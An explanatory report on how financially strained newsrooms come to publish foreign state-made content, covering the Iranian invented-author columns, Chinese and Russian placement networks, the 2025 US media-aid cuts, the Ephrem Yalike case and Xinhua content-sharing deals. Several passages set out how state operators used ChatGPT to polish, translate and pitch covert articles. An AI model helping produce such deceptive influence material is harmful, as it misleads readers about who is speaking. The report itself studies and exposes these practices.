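# How Cash-Strapped Newsrooms Come to Publish Foreign-Made Content, and What AI Changes

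## What counts as foreign content placement?

The Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida, ran an opinion column warning Americans about the consequences of the 2026 war with Iran. People in Iran had invented its supposed author, a freelance writer named Ervin B. Hoskins, along with six others, and had used ChatGPT to prepare his articles for editors.

OpenAI exposed the scheme in October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports nearly 100 articles under the names of the seven invented journalists. The Star's publisher, David Adlerstein, got the Hoskins column from PeaceVoice, which had supplied the paper for years. He found it thoughtful and did not check the author because he trusted PeaceVoice (Mina, *Iran's Borrowed Faces*, 2026). PeaceVoice said it had not known either.

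Foreign content placement means getting a news outlet to publish material made by or for a foreign state or its agents, when that state does not own the outlet. Governments do this everywhere, including in Florida, but most of the documented cases come from Africa, Latin America and Asia, where many outlets earn too little to pay staff reliably, buy agency news or check what people send them. China and Russia are the best-documented users of the practice. China began pushing its state media abroad in the early 2000s, and Russia has been placing work by invented reporters in African outlets since at least 2021.

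Foreign content placement doesn't have to involve false content. Mina points out that an article can make a fair criticism of American policy while hiding who commissioned it, which misleads readers about its source but not about the facts. Placement therefore differs from foreign information manipulation and interference, the term officials tend to use. *Beyond Bots*, from DAIDAC, a Nigerian centre that studies false information, defines that term as coordinated state-linked activity that is deceptive, misleading or coercive. A credited article from a Chinese state agency is placement, though it may involve no deception. Using a swarm of fake Twitter accounts is manipulation but not placement.

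The word "state" is harder to apply. Investigators usually infer a state's involvement from traces, such as working hours that match Beijing's or Cyrillic characters in a Word file. Mina notes that even OpenAI, which could watch the Iranian operators using its product, could not settle every question of responsibility. Many attributions to Russia, China or Iran are therefore only probable, some much more probable than others.

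### Routes, money and disclosure

The simplest route is wire copy, which is ready-written news that an agency supplies for other outlets to publish. *It is about their story* (Madrid-Morales, Börekci and colleagues, 2021) reports that readers of South Africa's Cape Times or Sunday Independent have a good chance of finding an article by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Xinhua signs content-sharing agreements with outlets abroad and often charges nothing. A government, or a firm working for it, can also buy a page, an insert or a single article, which the outlet should label as paid for. A client who wants no label can go through a middleman (a journalist, agency or fixer) who offers the article to editors without naming the client and passes on the payment. Someone can also submit an opinion piece under an invented author's name and ask for no money, which is apparently what happened with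 Hoskins.

Two questions sort these routes. Did the outlet tell readers where the text came from, and did money change hands?

| | No payment | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| **Origin disclosed** | A Chinese diplomat's signed opinion piece in an African newspaper | An article on the Peruvian news site Wapa, marked "patrocinado" (sponsored) |
| **Origin hidden** | The Hoskins column in Florida | An article by "Gregoire Cyrille Dongobada" in a newspaper in Burkina Faso |

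The Peruvian example comes from OpenAI's *Operation "Sponsored Discontent"* (2025). Accounts that OpenAI judged likely to be Chinese used ChatGPT to produce long Spanish-language articles about homelessness, fentanyl and political violence in the United States. News sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador published them.

Al Jazeera's investigative unit documented the Burkinabe case. In February 2022 a Togolese journalist, Aubin Koutele, messaged the newspaper on WhatsApp to ask on what terms it would run an already edited article. The editor promised to publish it if it met the paper's guidelines, then noticed that it had no byline. Koutele apologised and supplied Dongobada's name. The paper ran the article and Koutele later sent about $80, according to Ritzen (2025), in *The ‘ghost reporters’ writing pro-Russian propaganda in West Africa*. Dongobada, supposedly a military analyst in Paris, turned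 out not to exist. Koutele denies acting as an intermediary in any influence campaign and says he was helping colleagues get published.

Outlets marked "No payment" in the table still gained something, because free copy fills a page that they would otherwise have paid someone to fill.

The labels on material in the top row don't always make its source clear. Wapa's label, "Patrocinado", showed that somebody had paid but didn't identify them. Some other outlets in the same campaign printed the name of a Chinese company beside the author's, which is better, though readers would have had to look the company up to learn much from it. A Xinhua credit has the same weakness. It fully discloses the source to readers who know that the Chinese state owns Xinhua, but it is almost useless to those who think Xinhua is an independent news agency like Reuters. An outlet can therefore label honestly and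 still leave a good part of its audience about as uninformed as a covert article would have. How large a part is an empirical question, and it could be small. Calling such material covert is unfair to the editor who labelled it, but the material isn't necessarily harmless, because people may not read the label.

The difficulty in the bottom row is legal. The Burkinabe paper sold space without disclosing it, which violates ordinary journalistic ethics, but it is much less clear that this breaks a law. Rules against disguised advertising generally exist to protect buyers, and an essay on France's record in Africa doesn't advertise a product. The Florida publisher did even less wrong, since he printed a free column he liked from a supplier he knew. Pen names are an old custom, and governments may pay people to write down their opinions. Every step may therefore be lawful even though the reader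 is deceived about who is speaking. A law against this would have to be enforced against a client in another country or an editor who may also have been fooled.

### What lies outside the definition

Foreign content placement does not include what a state publishes on its own channels, because the audience can find out who owns them. China's television network CGTN has produced programmes in Nairobi since 2012, China Radio International has an FM station there, and the newspaper China Daily launched a weekly African edition. Michael Amoah, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, made the same distinction for Ritzen. He contrasted Russia's planted articles with France's approach, which he said works "through the proper state media", meaning France 24 and Radio France Internationale. The French foreign ministry replied that those outlets are strictly free and independent. Their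 independence affects how to classify a Radio France Internationale story that a local site reprints. If the French state funds the journalism but does not direct it, "made for a foreign state" seems the wrong description, though people who distrust the claim of independence will call it placement. The same test applies to Xinhua, which hardly anyone claims is independent.

Fake news sites are a related tactic. *Fake Cameroonian news sites spread pro-Russia, anti-France content* (2024), by the Atlantic Council's digital forensics team, DFRLab, traced the outlet Ebene Media TV to a Cameroonian business, CSS Engineering. The site published 37,918 articles between 2019 and April 2024. Its operators owned it, so they had no editor to persuade. Propagandists also need no editor when they copy a real outlet's logo and layout onto a forgery. Russian use of this tactic against the West rose by 850%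 in a year, according to NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands*.

Ordinary advertising is usually easy to distinguish from foreign content placement. Paid articles in Burkinabe papers usually promote a product or service, and the advertiser wants its name seen. Public relations is much harder to distinguish, because a company whose press release appears word for word in the business pages has done the same thing as an embassy whose statement a paper reprints. Private firms use this technique every day, so the definition depends on the client being a foreign state.

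### Who takes part

A full chain has five roles: client, writer, middleman, editor and republisher. Some chains are shorter, and one person can fill two roles.

The client is the hardest party to identify. Two months after the first article, Koutele offered the Burkinabe paper another and added, "The client agrees with the same price." WhatsApp had marked some of his messages as forwarded, so someone was probably sending him both the articles and the money. In other cases investigators have identified the client, such as the Company, a Russian network that had a budget of 7.3 million euros for ten months of 2024, according to *Propaganda Machine* (Peruchon and Layan, 2026).

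The writer may be the client's employee, a local journalist paid by the piece, or someone who has no idea what the work is for. The Russian half of OpenAI's October 2026 findings concerned a sham Latin American think tank, the Social Research Center, whose operators used people who did not know they were helping a Russian operation. The byline may also be invented. *Umbrae Ex Machina*, which the network-analysis company Graphika produced with the African group Code for Africa, uses "ghost reporter" for a byline on planted articles that belongs to no real journalist, and "fake expert" for an invented authority quoted in articles. It lists 35 ghost reporters and nine fake experts in English- and French-language African media, 38 of the 44 with high confidence.

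The editor decides whether to publish, usually knowing less than the middleman. The editor in Burkina Faso knew about the payment but not the client, and the publisher in Florida knew of nothing unusual. Republishers then copy what the editor ran. Graphika found that 138 websites had copied or quoted the 44 personas' material.

This copying is known as information laundering, in which a claim passes through successive outlets until its origin is lost and it looks independent. A middleman removes the client's name from the text, the newspaper adds its own, and the next site cites the newspaper. Vanguard's *AI 'expert' exposed* describes how a made-up analyst called Manuel Godsin spread from a large South African media group to other African outlets and the portal MSN. A fake expert can require fewer steps, because a real journalist at a real outlet may supply the article and only the quotation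 is false. Openly placed material can also lose its origin if a second site reprints a state agency's story and drops the credit.

Placing a story in a local outlet gives the client something its own channel lacks, which is access to readers who already visit the outlet and, in many cases, trust it. DAIDAC adds that a local or regional byline gives a story linguistic and cultural authenticity, and that platforms have built their defences to catch bots, whereas real people pass these stories on. Nina Jankowicz, a disinformation researcher whom Ritzen interviewed, thinks those defences helped push Russia towards paying middlemen, which it had to do once Facebook and Twitter began looking for fake Russian accounts and advertisements bought in roubles. The operators behind Newstop Africa, a Russian-run news brand, seem to have seen its lack of reputation as a problem, since OpenAI (2025) caught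 them writing promotional articles that listed it alongside legitimate outlets. When OpenAI compared campaigns in 2026, those that got stories into established outlets appeared to have reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Published articles also help persuade editors to take the next one, since an editor who searched for one of the seven personas invented by the Iranian operation could find earlier work and, for several of them, matching social media profiles.

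### The Breakout Scale

Investigators often describe how far an operation has spread with the Breakout Scale, which its inventor, Ben Nimmo, sets out in a chapter of the Carnegie Endowment collection by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022). It is based on how many communities have been exposed to the content and how many platforms carry it. A community is a like-minded group with a common source of news, and a local paper's readers count as one. Platforms include newspapers and celebrities as well as social media.

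| Category | What has happened | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, one community | Twitter bots that retweet only each other |
| 2 | Several platforms but no new community, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forgeries on over 300 platforms and forums, mostly unnoticed |
| 3 | Several platforms, with several communities sharing on each | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before the mainstream press reported it |
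| 4 | Mainstream media carry the content uncritically | A 2017 Los Angeles Times article that embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| 5 | Celebrities or politicians amplify it | Jeremy Corbyn, then Britain's opposition leader, unveiling documents that Secondary Infektion had leaked |
| 6 | It causes, or credibly threatens, a direct effect on events, law or diplomacy | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event staged by the Indian Chronicles operation |

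Nimmo cautions that the scale captures potential impact, because being seen is necessary but not sufficient for an operation to succeed. He also advises treating a long campaign as a series of moments, each with its own category. For example, the pro-Chinese operation Spamouflage was mostly in category 2 but briefly reached category 5 when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted one of its videos.

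Nimmo designed the scale for content that starts on social media and spreads from there. A placed article starts in the press, so one that gets into a mainstream outlet reaches Category 4 on the first day, however many people read it. OpenAI gave the Peruvian campaign a 4 because the sites have a wide readership, but said it could not independently establish how many people engaged with the articles. For a placed article, a 4 therefore mostly shows that an editor accepted it. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* similarly argues that the scale suits operations that seek virality and poorly suits those that never aimed for wide exposure. *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), from SKEMA Publika, a French business school's think tank, sets a much stricter standard. It defines influence as a change in behaviour, measured against what would probably have happened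 without the operation, which neither a category number nor a count of articles comes close to showing.

### What generative AI does with text

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that writes, translates or makes images on request. The user types an instruction, pastes in any source material, and gets a finished text within seconds or minutes. The user can then ask for a shorter version, a different tone or another language. The text reads fluently whether or not it is true. The Iranian operators gave ChatGPT a draft and a publication's submission guidelines, asked how well the draft met them, approved the revisions they liked and then requested a covering email to the editor. They also had it write a professional biography for one of the invented authors. The people behind the Peruvian articles took Chinese-language pieces that were already public and asked for longer versions in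 Spanish, which the news sites often published the same day.

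## Why do newsrooms short of money accept it?

ChatGPT let the people behind those Spanish articles produce them quickly, but editors in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador still had to be willing to publish them. Editors who can't pay reporters have the most reason to accept such articles, especially if they are paid to run them.

### Income, wages and the price of news

Reporters Without Borders (RSF), which ranks countries by press freedom, judged in 2025 that news outlets in 160 of 180 countries reach financial stability "with difficulty" or not at all, according to the Press Council of South Africa's *Economic fragility a leading threat* (2025). Outlets were closing for economic reasons in nearly a third of countries.

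Advertising used to pay for much of this journalism. Sabet and Abbott (2026), in *The Impact of Ending U.S. International Media Assistance*, describe how technology platforms took the advertisers, while readers who get their news from search engines, social media and now AI tools visit publishers' sites less. Large city outlets can sometimes live on commercial income, but *The “Authoritarian Utopia”*, a spring 2026 survey by the Dutch press-freedom group Free Press Unlimited, finds that small rural ones mostly can't, because few advertisers want to reach their audiences and local officials have little wish to fund reporters who investigate them.

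When private advertisers leave, government advertising is often what remains, and the government can withdraw it. An outlet that depends on this advertising has a reason to please the government's foreign friends as well, even if they never pay the outlet anything.

Wages are low enough that small sums matter. Journalists in the Central African Republic earn about 75,000 CFA francs (€114) a month, according to *In the Central African Republic, a former propagandist lifts the veil* (Peruchon, 2024), an investigation for the non-profit Forbidden Stories. Many community radio stations in Mozambique run on volunteers, typically unemployed young people who leave as soon as they find a salaried job. The stations lose their training, and the person deciding what to broadcast may have been there only a few months. Stations in Zambia and Zimbabwe accept free taxi rides for their staff and swap advertising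 time for internet access. Some of the journalists Free Press Unlimited surveyed were skipping meals to keep reporting.

News itself also costs money. Most Ugandan radio stations can't afford their own reporters, so they subscribe to Uganda Radio Network, a local agency that supplies 120 outlets. Donors kept the agency going, according to Megatrends Afrika's *Debating Trump 2.0 and Implications for Africa* (2025). When it tried crowdfunding, it raised €3,019 of the €92,448 it needed. International agencies negotiate prices client by client and rarely publish them, so outsiders can seldom say how much a free Xinhua feed saves a particular paper. A station that would otherwise have no foreign news may save nothing, but it gets a fuller bulletin.

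Newspapers also routinely sell space. In August 2024, two men who called themselves Belarusian journalists met Olivier Monodji, editor-in-chief of the Chadian newspaper Le Pays, to discuss advertorials, or paid articles, and he agreed to their proposal. *In the Sahel, journalists, activists and NGOs in the crosshairs* (Peruchon and Layan, 2026) identifies the men as Russian agents. The proposal may not have looked strange to an editor who already sold advertorials. Because such sales are routine, it is hard to tell afterwards which editors were corrupt and which sold a page without looking into the client.

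### What the 2025 cuts removed

Foreign donors had been covering part of the gap, and the United States was the largest. On 24 January 2025 the Trump administration ordered an immediate stop to foreign aid programmes and payments, including payments for work partners had already finished. Sabet and Abbott identified 54 media projects at USAID, the American aid agency, and the government cancelled all but a small one in Cuba.

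Estimates of American media aid differ because they count different things. Congress approved $271.5 million for "independent media and free flow of information" in the 2024 financial year, but only about $150 million of that directly funded journalism and media support, according to Internews Europe's *Crisis in Journalism* (2025). The rest went to related causes such as digital rights. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, using its own categories, counted $133 million for 2024, about 35% of all government aid to media worldwide. About $140 million a year is therefore a fair estimate for journalism, and newsrooms received only a minority of that as grants. Much of the rest paid for training, legal help and the American organisations that ran the projects.

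USAID supported more than 700 outlets and 6,000 journalists, according to a 2023 agency fact sheet quoted in ICIJ's *Foreign aid freeze decimates investigative news outlets internationally* (2025). Two surveys in 2026 looked at what happened after the freeze.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Sabet and Abbott | 177 outlets and support groups in 41 countries | The median US grantee lost about $50,000, or 35–40% of annual revenue. Its staff fell from 16 to 10 and its journalists from 8 to 6 |
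| Free Press Unlimited | 57 partners, mostly in Asia, Africa, Latin America and eastern Europe | 37% lost between a quarter and half of their budget and 26% lost more than half. About 80% cut staff and pay |

Free Press Unlimited counted cuts by every donor, including European governments, so its figures don't measure only the American cuts. Neither survey could include outlets that had already closed, so both probably understate the harm somewhat. But both mainly covered outlets that donors had chosen to support. About thirty outlets in Sabet and Abbott's sample had never received American money, and their staffing changed less, by a statistically insignificant amount. Most commercial newspapers in Africa or Latin America resemble that group more than the grantees.

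The damage to grantees could be severe. One Salvadoran outlet went from seventeen people to four and cut its output by about 70%. A Zambian media support group lost over $400,000 and went from ten staff to four. In Colombia, USAID had covered a large part of the budgets of tiny newsrooms in cities such as Barranquilla and Ibagué, and the editor Juanita León doubted they would survive, according to the Reuters Institute's *Shattered by a perfect storm*. Internews, a non-profit that distributed much of the American money, lost 95% of a $126 million allocation, according to Scientific American's *Science journalism on the ropes worldwide as U.S. aid cuts bite*.

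The cuts to American broadcasting involved far more money. The US Agency for Global Media, which funds Voice of America (VOA), Radio Free Asia and several sister stations, had over $886 million in 2024 and an audience of 420 million, according to *The cost of silence*, from the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ). Radio Free Asia stopped producing content and the others cut back drastically. Congress has since voted about $653 million for 2026, so some of the broadcasting may return.

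Small stations had been relaying VOA's programmes. Kennedy Wema, who runs Radio Soleil in the eastern Congolese city of Butembo, told RSF, in a statement republished by allAfrica, that his station didn't know how to fill the empty slots. American law was meant to shield VOA's journalists from government direction, a protection Xinhua's journalists lack. But Radio Soleil relied on a free foreign supplier for part of its schedule before 2025, and a different one could now fill those slots.

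Interviewees in several countries, including Zambia, told Sabet and Abbott that the Russian and Chinese governments had offered to pay for airtime and provide training, and a Jordanian journalist said RT, the Russian state network, had approached him. Sabet and Abbott judge that this outreach was limited to specific countries. Several of Free Press Unlimited's partners also received foreign offers, either to take over their platforms or to pay for certain stories. Nobody has counted how many newsrooms accepted. A count would be useful because the people reporting these offers also want Western funding restored, and Free Press Unlimited cites the offers in its case to European governments, though that is no reason to disbelieve them.

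### Ephrem Yalike

Ephrem Yalike, a journalist from the Central African Republic, has described in detail what it was like to accept. He was studying law and writing for small Bangui newspapers to pay for it. In January 2018 he covered the first delivery of Russian weapons to his country, which was coming out of a civil war, and he thought the weapons would bring peace. He later wrote about defence for Le Potentiel Centrafricain, a website that supports President Faustin-Archange Touadéra.

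In November 2019 a Russian who called himself Micha met him at a Bangui patisserie and offered him 30,000 CFA francs (€45) an article to publish communiqués favourable to the army and its Russian partners. Three articles brought in 90,000 francs, more than the usual monthly pay of 75,000, and he had a family to support. "I had no doubts. I liked it," he told Peruchon. He also told the Associated Press, in ABC News' *A former staffer exposes how Russia's disinformation machine worked*, that he believed at first he was doing the right thing.

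His job grew from writing into acting as a middleman. Each morning he gathered press coverage of the Russians and wrote articles denying the criticism in it. He took these to other Bangui newspapers without naming the client, and each journalist who helped got 10,000 francs (€15). He also found guests for a radio station, who received 20,000 francs each to praise government decisions. He earned much more than the journalists and guests did. At the peak he collected 500,000 francs a month in cash, nearly seven times the usual wage, from the Russian headquarters near the presidential residence.

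In early 2022 Micha flew Yalike to Bouar, in the west, to write about two wounded Fulani herders whom Russian fighters had supposedly rescued from rebels. Yalike doubted the story and challenged Micha, who admitted that the Russians had attacked the herders by mistake. Yalike wrote the false version anyway. In March a rival newspaper, Les Dernières Nouvelles, printed the true story, and the Russians bought up almost every copy in Bangui. They suspected Yalike of leaking it. Micha and an interpreter, both carrying pistols, drove him into a forest 26 kilometres from the city, searched his phone and threatened to kill him.

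He was still finding radio guests for them that October, about half a year later. He had wanted to leave, but Micha had told him they would have control over him wherever he went. Money and patriotism can explain why he took the first article, but by the end of 2022 fear was at least part of why he continued.

Officials stopped Ephrem Yalike at Bangui airport in February 2024 as his wife and child flew out. He crossed the Ubangi river into the Democratic Republic of the Congo and hid there for months, until President Emmanuel Macron intervened to bring him to France. Forbidden Stories identified Micha as Mikhail Prudnikov, and the European Union sanctioned Prudnikov in May 2025. France then refused Yalike asylum. PPLAAF's *France* (2026), a July press release from a platform for African whistleblowers, warned that he might have to return home, where he would be in grave danger. The French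 asylum court reversed the refusal on 27 November 2026, according to Dakaractu's *Le lanceur d’alerte centrafricain Ephrem Yalike obtient finalement l'asile en France* (2026).

Much of this is Yalike's own testimony, though he brought a hard drive of articles and messages from his handlers. A recorded call also supports his account of the radio guests. Patrick Mogani, who then ran Le Potentiel Centrafricain, says he doesn't know Yalike. The site had published articles under Yalike's name, and a 2021 photograph shows the two men together.

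### An editor's sums

Suppose someone offers the owner and editor of a small paper a fee to publish a ready-written political article. The figures below are in Central African CFA francs, the currency of both Chad and the Central African Republic. Some come from real cases and some are guesses.

| Item | CFA francs | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | 50,000 | Documented: the lowest payment in the Chadian case |
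| Reporter's time saved | 6,000 | Assumed: two days' work. A day costs 3,000, from the documented wage of 75,000 and an assumed 25-day month |
| Cost of checking the author and client | 5,000 | Assumed: one day's work and some phone calls |
| Loss if exposed | 500,000 | Four months without pay (300,000 at the documented wage), as Monodji spent four months in prison, plus an assumed 200,000 for lawyers and lost advertising |
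| Chance of exposure | 2% | Assumed |

Publishing brings in 56,000 francs. Exposure would cost 500,000 francs, but at a 2% chance the expected cost is only 10,000. The editor therefore gains 46,000 francs on average, about 60% of a reporter's monthly wage, for almost no work. Refusing makes financial sense only if the chance of exposure is above about 11%, where the expected cost matches the payment.

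The roughly $80 that the Burkinabe newspaper received is close to this fee. Larger fees change the result a lot. Peruchon and Layan found internal accounts of the Company listing payments of $250 to $700 for articles in West African media. At about 600 francs to the dollar, $250 is 150,000 francs, and the editor would accept that fee unless the risk were above about 31%.

Checking would cost the editor a tenth of his 56,000 fee, but a successful check would reveal a client he can't decently work for, and he would lose the whole fee. A paid editor who doesn't check may prefer not to know. If so, free checking tools wouldn't change his behaviour much.

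Free articles bring no fee. If exposure would mean embarrassment costing 100,000 francs rather than prison (also an assumption), the expected loss is 2,000 francs, so a check costing 5,000 is not worth it. Even an honest editor would skip it, which is probably close to what happened with the Florida publisher who trusted his supplier. Cheaper checking could help him.

The fee often goes to an individual journalist, while the paper bears the damage to its reputation. In Chad, journalists earned the 50,000 to 200,000 francs. The offer is better than it looks in the table for a reporter who keeps the money and can blame an editor if things go wrong.

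The weakest numbers are the chance of exposure and the harm it would do, which depend more on politics than on the newsroom's finances. Chadian security agents filmed the Russians' event from a balcony and arrested the two men. In March 2025 the authorities arrested Monodji and three other journalists, but the charges were dismissed after the journalists showed they had acted in good faith. In Mali, where the military government is friendly to Moscow, an editor exposed for running a pro-Russian article would presumably have little to fear from the police. Refusing may carry its own risks, which the table leaves out. Journalists in Bangui all remember the unsolved killing in July 2018 of three Russian reporters who had come to investigate the Wagner Group, the Russian mercenary company.

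### Is poverty the cause?

Rich newspapers have also taken foreign governments' money. The Washington Post, the Wall Street Journal and Britain's Daily Telegraph all carried China Watch, a paid supplement produced by China Daily, though none of them needed the money to buy agency news. They labeled it as outside material and sold the space under large advertising contracts, which is quite different from a reporter taking €15 to slip an unsigned article into the paper. Newspapers clearly don't have to be poor to publish paid foreign content. Poverty could still be close to necessary for cheap, covert placements, since a paper with well-paid staff and many subscribers has more to lose and would hardly notice the fee.

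Poverty alone isn't enough to explain it either. Les Dernières Nouvelles worked in the same poor city as the papers that took Yalike's articles, yet it printed the story the Russians most wanted to hide. It is only one newspaper, and its finances aren't public, but its example counts against the idea that low income alone decides whether a paper accepts such articles.

A newsroom's owner can influence what it publishes more than its need for money does. Rodrigo Duterte's government in the Philippines pressed the owner of the Philippine Daily Inquirer to sell to a friendly businessman, and Liberian politicians used radio stations under their influence to spread false election claims. These cases are domestic, but an owner who publishes to please a politician can do the same for a foreign ally. State media often follow their governments. Le Sahel, Niger's state daily, presented a Russian-backed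 youth conference in Mali as a prelude to the new alliance between Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso, which was how the Russians wanted it presented. Niger's military rulers belong to the alliance, which is enough to explain the coverage without any payment.

Editors may also agree with the article. Yalike did at first, and the Florida publisher liked the Hoskins column. The two motives are hard to separate, since an editor who likes the argument will accept a lower fee, and one who needs the money may find the argument more convincing.

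Emeka Umejei, a Nigerian scholar of Chinese media in Africa, holds that South Africa's press resists this kind of influence better than Nigeria's. Sithole's *How money shapes what we read* describes fragile business models in Nigeria and a relatively mature media system in South Africa, which would fit that view. But South Africa has both richer outlets and stronger institutions, so the contrast can't show which one explains the resistance. There are also exceptions in South Africa, such as the Cape Times and the Sunday Independent, which have run Xinhua stories. Chinese state-linked investors bought a fifth of the two papers' parent group in 2013, and at least for those titles, ownership looks like a better explanation than national wealth or institutions.

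Poverty is probably the main influence on the price of a placed article. It explains why one can cost €15 in Bangui and why someone with a modest budget can buy hundreds, but it does less to explain which outlets agree to publish them.

Researchers could test this by matching outlets in one country that lost American money in the 2025 cuts with similar outlets that never had any, and counting the Xinhua stories, unlabelled paid articles and known ghost reporters in each group before and after January 2025. If poverty leads newsrooms to accept this content, the count should rise faster among the outlets that lost money. One flaw in the test is that donors tended to pick independent-minded newsrooms, which are the least likely to give in. Washington also withdrew its diplomatic protection along with its money, so fear could also explain a rise. Uganda Radio Network's 120 clients might make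 a better sample, since many are ordinary stations and what they lost was news copy.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how much foreign-made material poorer and richer outlets run. Sabet and Abbott surveyed outlets with and without American support, but they asked about revenue, staff and output, not foreign-made material. A 2019 study of seven African countries, summarised in the University of Cape Town's *How foreign aid shapes journalism in Africa* (2019), found that journalists worried that foreign money limited their stories, but also that critical journalism would disappear without it. It didn't measure whether poorer outlets accepted such limits more often.

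A pilot project at the Erich Brost Institute in Dortmund, described by Sara Namusoga-Kaale and Susanne Fengler for Megatrends Afrika, comes closest to testing whether poverty leads newsrooms to accept foreign offers. It will use interviews and experiments to study how media people decide whether to take an offer "from Beijing or Berlin", comparing Uganda, where Western donors are strong, with Tanzania, where China is strong. The two countries differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of poverty, but the project could do so by making the same offers to richer and poorer outlets within each country.

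## How do content-sharing deals with state news agencies work?

Beijing often makes its offers through signed agreements. On 25 August 2023, while Xinhua's president, Fu Hua, was visiting Lusaka, the agency signed separate agreements with Zambia's government news service (ZANIS), its national broadcaster (ZNBC) and a radio station, Zambezi FM. The ZANIS agreement covered news exchange, video and training for journalists, according to Lingua Sinica, a record of Chinese media activity abroad kept by the China Media Project, a research group. Xinhua also gave ZANIS laptops and hard drives.

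ZANIS is a government department with staff in over a hundred districts. Its director, Loyce Saili, said it passes its news on to television and radio stations, newspapers and websites (Lusaka Times, *Xinhua donates laptops, hard drives to ZANIS*, 2023). One agreement can therefore bring Xinhua's copy within reach of many outlets that have not signed one. Some smaller African media houses get Xinhua's copy through a larger outlet or a state broadcaster, according to Eisenman's *China's Media Propaganda in Africa* (2023), a report for the United States Institute of Peace, which Congress founded.

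### Who signs

State news agencies usually sign these deals with other state bodies, often during a diplomatic visit. When Premier Li Qiang visited Jakarta in May 2025, Indonesia's state news agency, ANTARA, announced agreements with both Xinhua and China Media Group, the state broadcaster that runs CGTN. They were two of eight deals between the governments, which also covered tuberculosis and agricultural exports. The Brazilian public broadcaster EBC made its agreement with Xinhua in April 2023, when President Lula met Xi Jinping in Beijing.

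The people who approve these deals may know little about the media. *Global China and African Journalistic Agency* describes a December 2023 interview with an official in Zambia's information ministry who had played a key role in approving ZNBC's memorandum with Xinhua. The official thought Xinhua was CGTN, the television network. The paper also cites African diplomats in Beijing, who said that media cooperation, unlike loans, was low on their governments' agendas before summits with China, if it appeared at all. A government that gives a deal such low priority will probably sign something close to what the other side wants.

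### The text of an agreement

Few of these agreements are public. One exception is Senado Federal's *Convênio de Cooperação Técnica Nº 36/2006* (2006), which the Brazilian Senate's news agency signed with Xinhua.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Price | Free in both directions |
| Material | Whatever Xinhua puts on its open service in Portuguese and Spanish, but not its subscriber service |
| Credit | Anyone using the material must name the source |
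| Editing | Each side must show items in full, including the credits |
| Limits | No political, ideological or commercial propaganda, and no passing items to third parties without consent |
| Duration | 60 months, though either side can leave with 30 days' notice |

The Senate's agency could go five years without publishing a Xinhua story and still comply with the agreement. The rule on showing items in full apparently stopped its editors from cutting a paragraph they doubted, but they could leave out the whole story or run another story beside it.

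The agreement with Xinhua, a Chinese state agency, bans propaganda but doesn't define it, so the ban probably had little effect. The free material wasn't worth much because it was already on Xinhua's open service. Xinhua mainly gained a formal relationship with a foreign parliament, and one of the agreement's stated aims is closer ties between the two countries' parliaments and cultures.

This is only one agreement, made in 2006 with an unusual partner, and later ones cover more. EBC's 2019 agreement with China Media Group also ran for 60 months but included joint productions, technology and staff training, according to Agência Brasil's *Brazil’s and China’s communication firms expand cooperation* (2019).

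### What the outlet receives

Most deals center on text and photographs, which Xinhua often supplies free. It also helps with translation. Indonesia's ANTARA first signed with Xinhua in June 2019 and extended the agreement in 2021. The two agencies translate Chinese news into Indonesian and adapt it for local readers, according to *Indonesia*, Han and Rakhmat's Freedom House study of Chinese influence on the country's media. Some of ANTARA's subscribers got a two-month free trial. ANTARA's newer memorandum with China Media Group adds joint production and exchanges of technology and staff, according to Lingua Sinica's *CMG Signs Media Cooperation Agreement with Antara News Agency*.

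EBC's records give a rare indication of what free copy is worth. Its 2023 agreement with Xinhua covers free text and images. Less than three months later, a 12-month contract with Reuters took effect at 132,037 reais a month (roughly $27,000 at the time), more than half of it for video. The two Reuters services most like Xinhua's free offer, a ready-to-publish news service and a picture service, together cost 20,192 reais a month, or about $4,200. A small newspaper would presumably pay less than a national broadcaster, but for many even a tenth of that would be a serious expense.

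EBC took Xinhua's free feed and also bought Reuters' expensive one, so Xinhua didn't replace Reuters there. An outlet that can't afford Reuters can't use both.

Equipment matters most to outlets that are starting something new. In 2023, ZANIS was about to launch a television channel and had never broadcast, so Saili wanted training in television production. China has also given equipment to the Ghana News Agency, Somalia's national broadcaster and the Liberia Broadcasting System. Reuters also installs equipment for its clients but keeps ownership, and a client that doesn't return the equipment owes $10,000.

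### What the outlet owes

The written obligations in these deals can be very light. The American agency Associated Press (AP) has had a relationship with Xinhua since 1972. According to the China Media Project (2024), AP's chief executive told US senators in 2019 that the two agencies could share up to five stories and five photographs a day, that using them was optional, and that AP published none of the stories.

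The Solomon Star, a leading newspaper in the Solomon Islands, received nearly $140,000 from the Chinese government after pledging to "promote the truth about China's generosity", according to Carreon and Belford, who relied on a leaked document and interviews in *Solomon Islands Newspaper Promised to “Promote China” in Return for Funding*. The paper used the money to replace old and broken equipment. Its chief of staff denied that the deal had affected coverage and said the paper had asked the Australian embassy for the same help for years without success. "China is a doer, others are talkers," the chief of staff said, as quoted in International IDEA's *Solomon Islands* (2023). The owners' pledge doesn't show whether reporters followed it.

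Elsewhere the obligations are mostly informal. In *Global China and African Journalistic Agency*, several African journalists who had trained in China say that Chinese journalists and media managers later asked them for positive stories. One worked for the Kenya Broadcasting Corporation (KBC) and reproduced several articles at the request of contacts at China Media Group. He said he had seen China's development for himself and thought Kenyans could learn from it.

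Embassies also try to influence journalists and editors directly. According to Eisenman, Chinese officials gave Kenyan journalists phones, laptops, shopping vouchers and paid holidays for favourable coverage before major events. He also quotes the head of the foreign desk at the Nigerian newspaper This Day, who said Chinese embassy staff go straight to the editor-in-chief, after which a reporter's critical story may not run. None of this requires a contract, so a journalist at an outlet with no agreement could face the same pressure.

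### How the copy is credited

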